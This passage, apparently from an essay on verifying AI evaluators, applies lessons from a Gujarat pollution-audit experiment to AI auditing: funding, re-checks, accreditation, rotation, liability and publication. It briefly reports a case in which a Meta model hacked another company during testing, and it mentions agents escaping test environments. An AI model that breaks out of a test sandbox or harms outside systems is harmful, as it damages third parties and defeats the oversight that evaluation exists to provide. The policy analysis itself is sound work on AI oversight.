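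The proposal's many co-authors call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests starting with a central fund and a fixed fee. Developers could contribute in proportion to their spending on training, and a public body could assign the auditors. Qualified auditors are so few that this body could hardly assign them at random, but it could still make the choice instead of the developer. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, including METR, and would probably gain work from the proposal. That is a reason to examine its case for more auditing carefully, although the proposals on disclosure and waiting periods would restrict auditors themselves.

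Outside testers can also cause accidents. In August 2026, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed a partner's misconfiguration for the hack. Meta had an interest in blaming somebody else, so its account needs confirmation. If it is right, a mistake by the people checking the model helped it do harm. Before an evaluator runs a model with hacking skills, somebody should confirm that the evaluator's test environment is sealed, as they would for the developer's.

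### Who verifies the verifier?

If a verifier needs checking, so does whoever checks the verifier, but the chain can be short. In Gujarat, auditors measured pollution from plants, and colleges checked a fifth of the auditors' readings. The colleges weren't competing with the auditors for customers, because they had a different licence and could not audit these plants.

Suppose an auditor gains G from a false report, a re-check happens with probability c, the re-check detects the lie with probability d, and an auditor that is caught loses L. Lying doesn't pay, on average, if:

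c × d × L > G

In an invented example, an auditor gains $500 in repeat business from a false report. If the chance of a re-check is 20% and re-checks detect 90% of lies, the penalty for being caught has to exceed about $2,800 to make lying unprofitable. If half the re-checkers are corrupt and report nothing, the penalty has to exceed about $5,600. The checkers at the top of the chain can therefore be quite imperfect, provided that somebody imposes the larger penalty.

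The same calculation is less reassuring for AI models, because lies and mistakes are harder to detect. If a re-check had only a 10% chance of exposing a false claim about a model, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $25,000 to deter lying for the same $500 gain. A developer's repeat business is also worth far more than $500. The formula deals only with dishonesty, and a larger penalty won't fix an honest evaluator's flawed test.

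Accreditation is the most common answer. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator already had this power, but it lacked evidence of which auditors were lying until the colleges repeated the auditors' measurements. An accrediting body for AI auditors would likewise need to repeat some of their work, because checking their qualifications would show only that they were capable of doing the job.

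Rotation failed in Gujarat too. A three-year limit doesn't help much if the next auditor also depends on the plant's goodwill. In AI, rotation would also waste knowledge, since a METR team that had just learned Anthropic's systems would have to leave. Rotation seems more useful as a supplement, for example by replacing two of the six people each year so that newcomers can question what the others have come to accept.

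Random assignment removes the incentive to please the customer, but it doesn't by itself make anyone careful. Duflo and colleagues point out that a randomly assigned auditor on a low fee might still skip the measurements. They think the parts of their reform depended on each other, because without re-checks plants could have undermined the higher fee with side payments, and without random assignment auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency.

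Liability gives a verifier a reason to be careful, but only about losses it could pay. An evaluation firm with $20 million in assets that wrongly cleared a model could pay only 0.2% of a $10 billion loss, so the rest wouldn't affect its decisions. Insurance could help, because an insurer that expected to pay would have its own reason to examine the evaluator's methods. But very high liability might drive away careful evaluators, or lead them to reject every model. For the supplier payment, a bank could afford to refund the $240,000 after a wrong attestation, and having to do so would give it a good reason to check who opened the account.

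Publication lets people outside the chain find mistakes, as the public certificate logs do for websites. METR's freedom to publish is valuable for this reason, but other experts can only criticise evidence they can see. Specific wording also makes mistakes easier to find. A single escape would disprove an evaluator's claim that agents can't leave a particular test environment, but hardly any later event could disprove a claim that a developer's risk is "low".

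A mistake in verifying a supplier payment usually comes to light within weeks, because the real supplier complains when the money doesn't arrive. After a few hundred payments, the company knows which clerks and banks to believe. But an evaluator that wrongly clears a model for publication may not find out for years, and the first sign of the mistake could be the catastrophe the evaluation was meant to prevent. Developers and governments can't wait for such a long track record before deciding whom to trust, so they have to judge evaluators on smaller predictions that can be tested sooner, such as whether a safeguard will survive a month of attacks.
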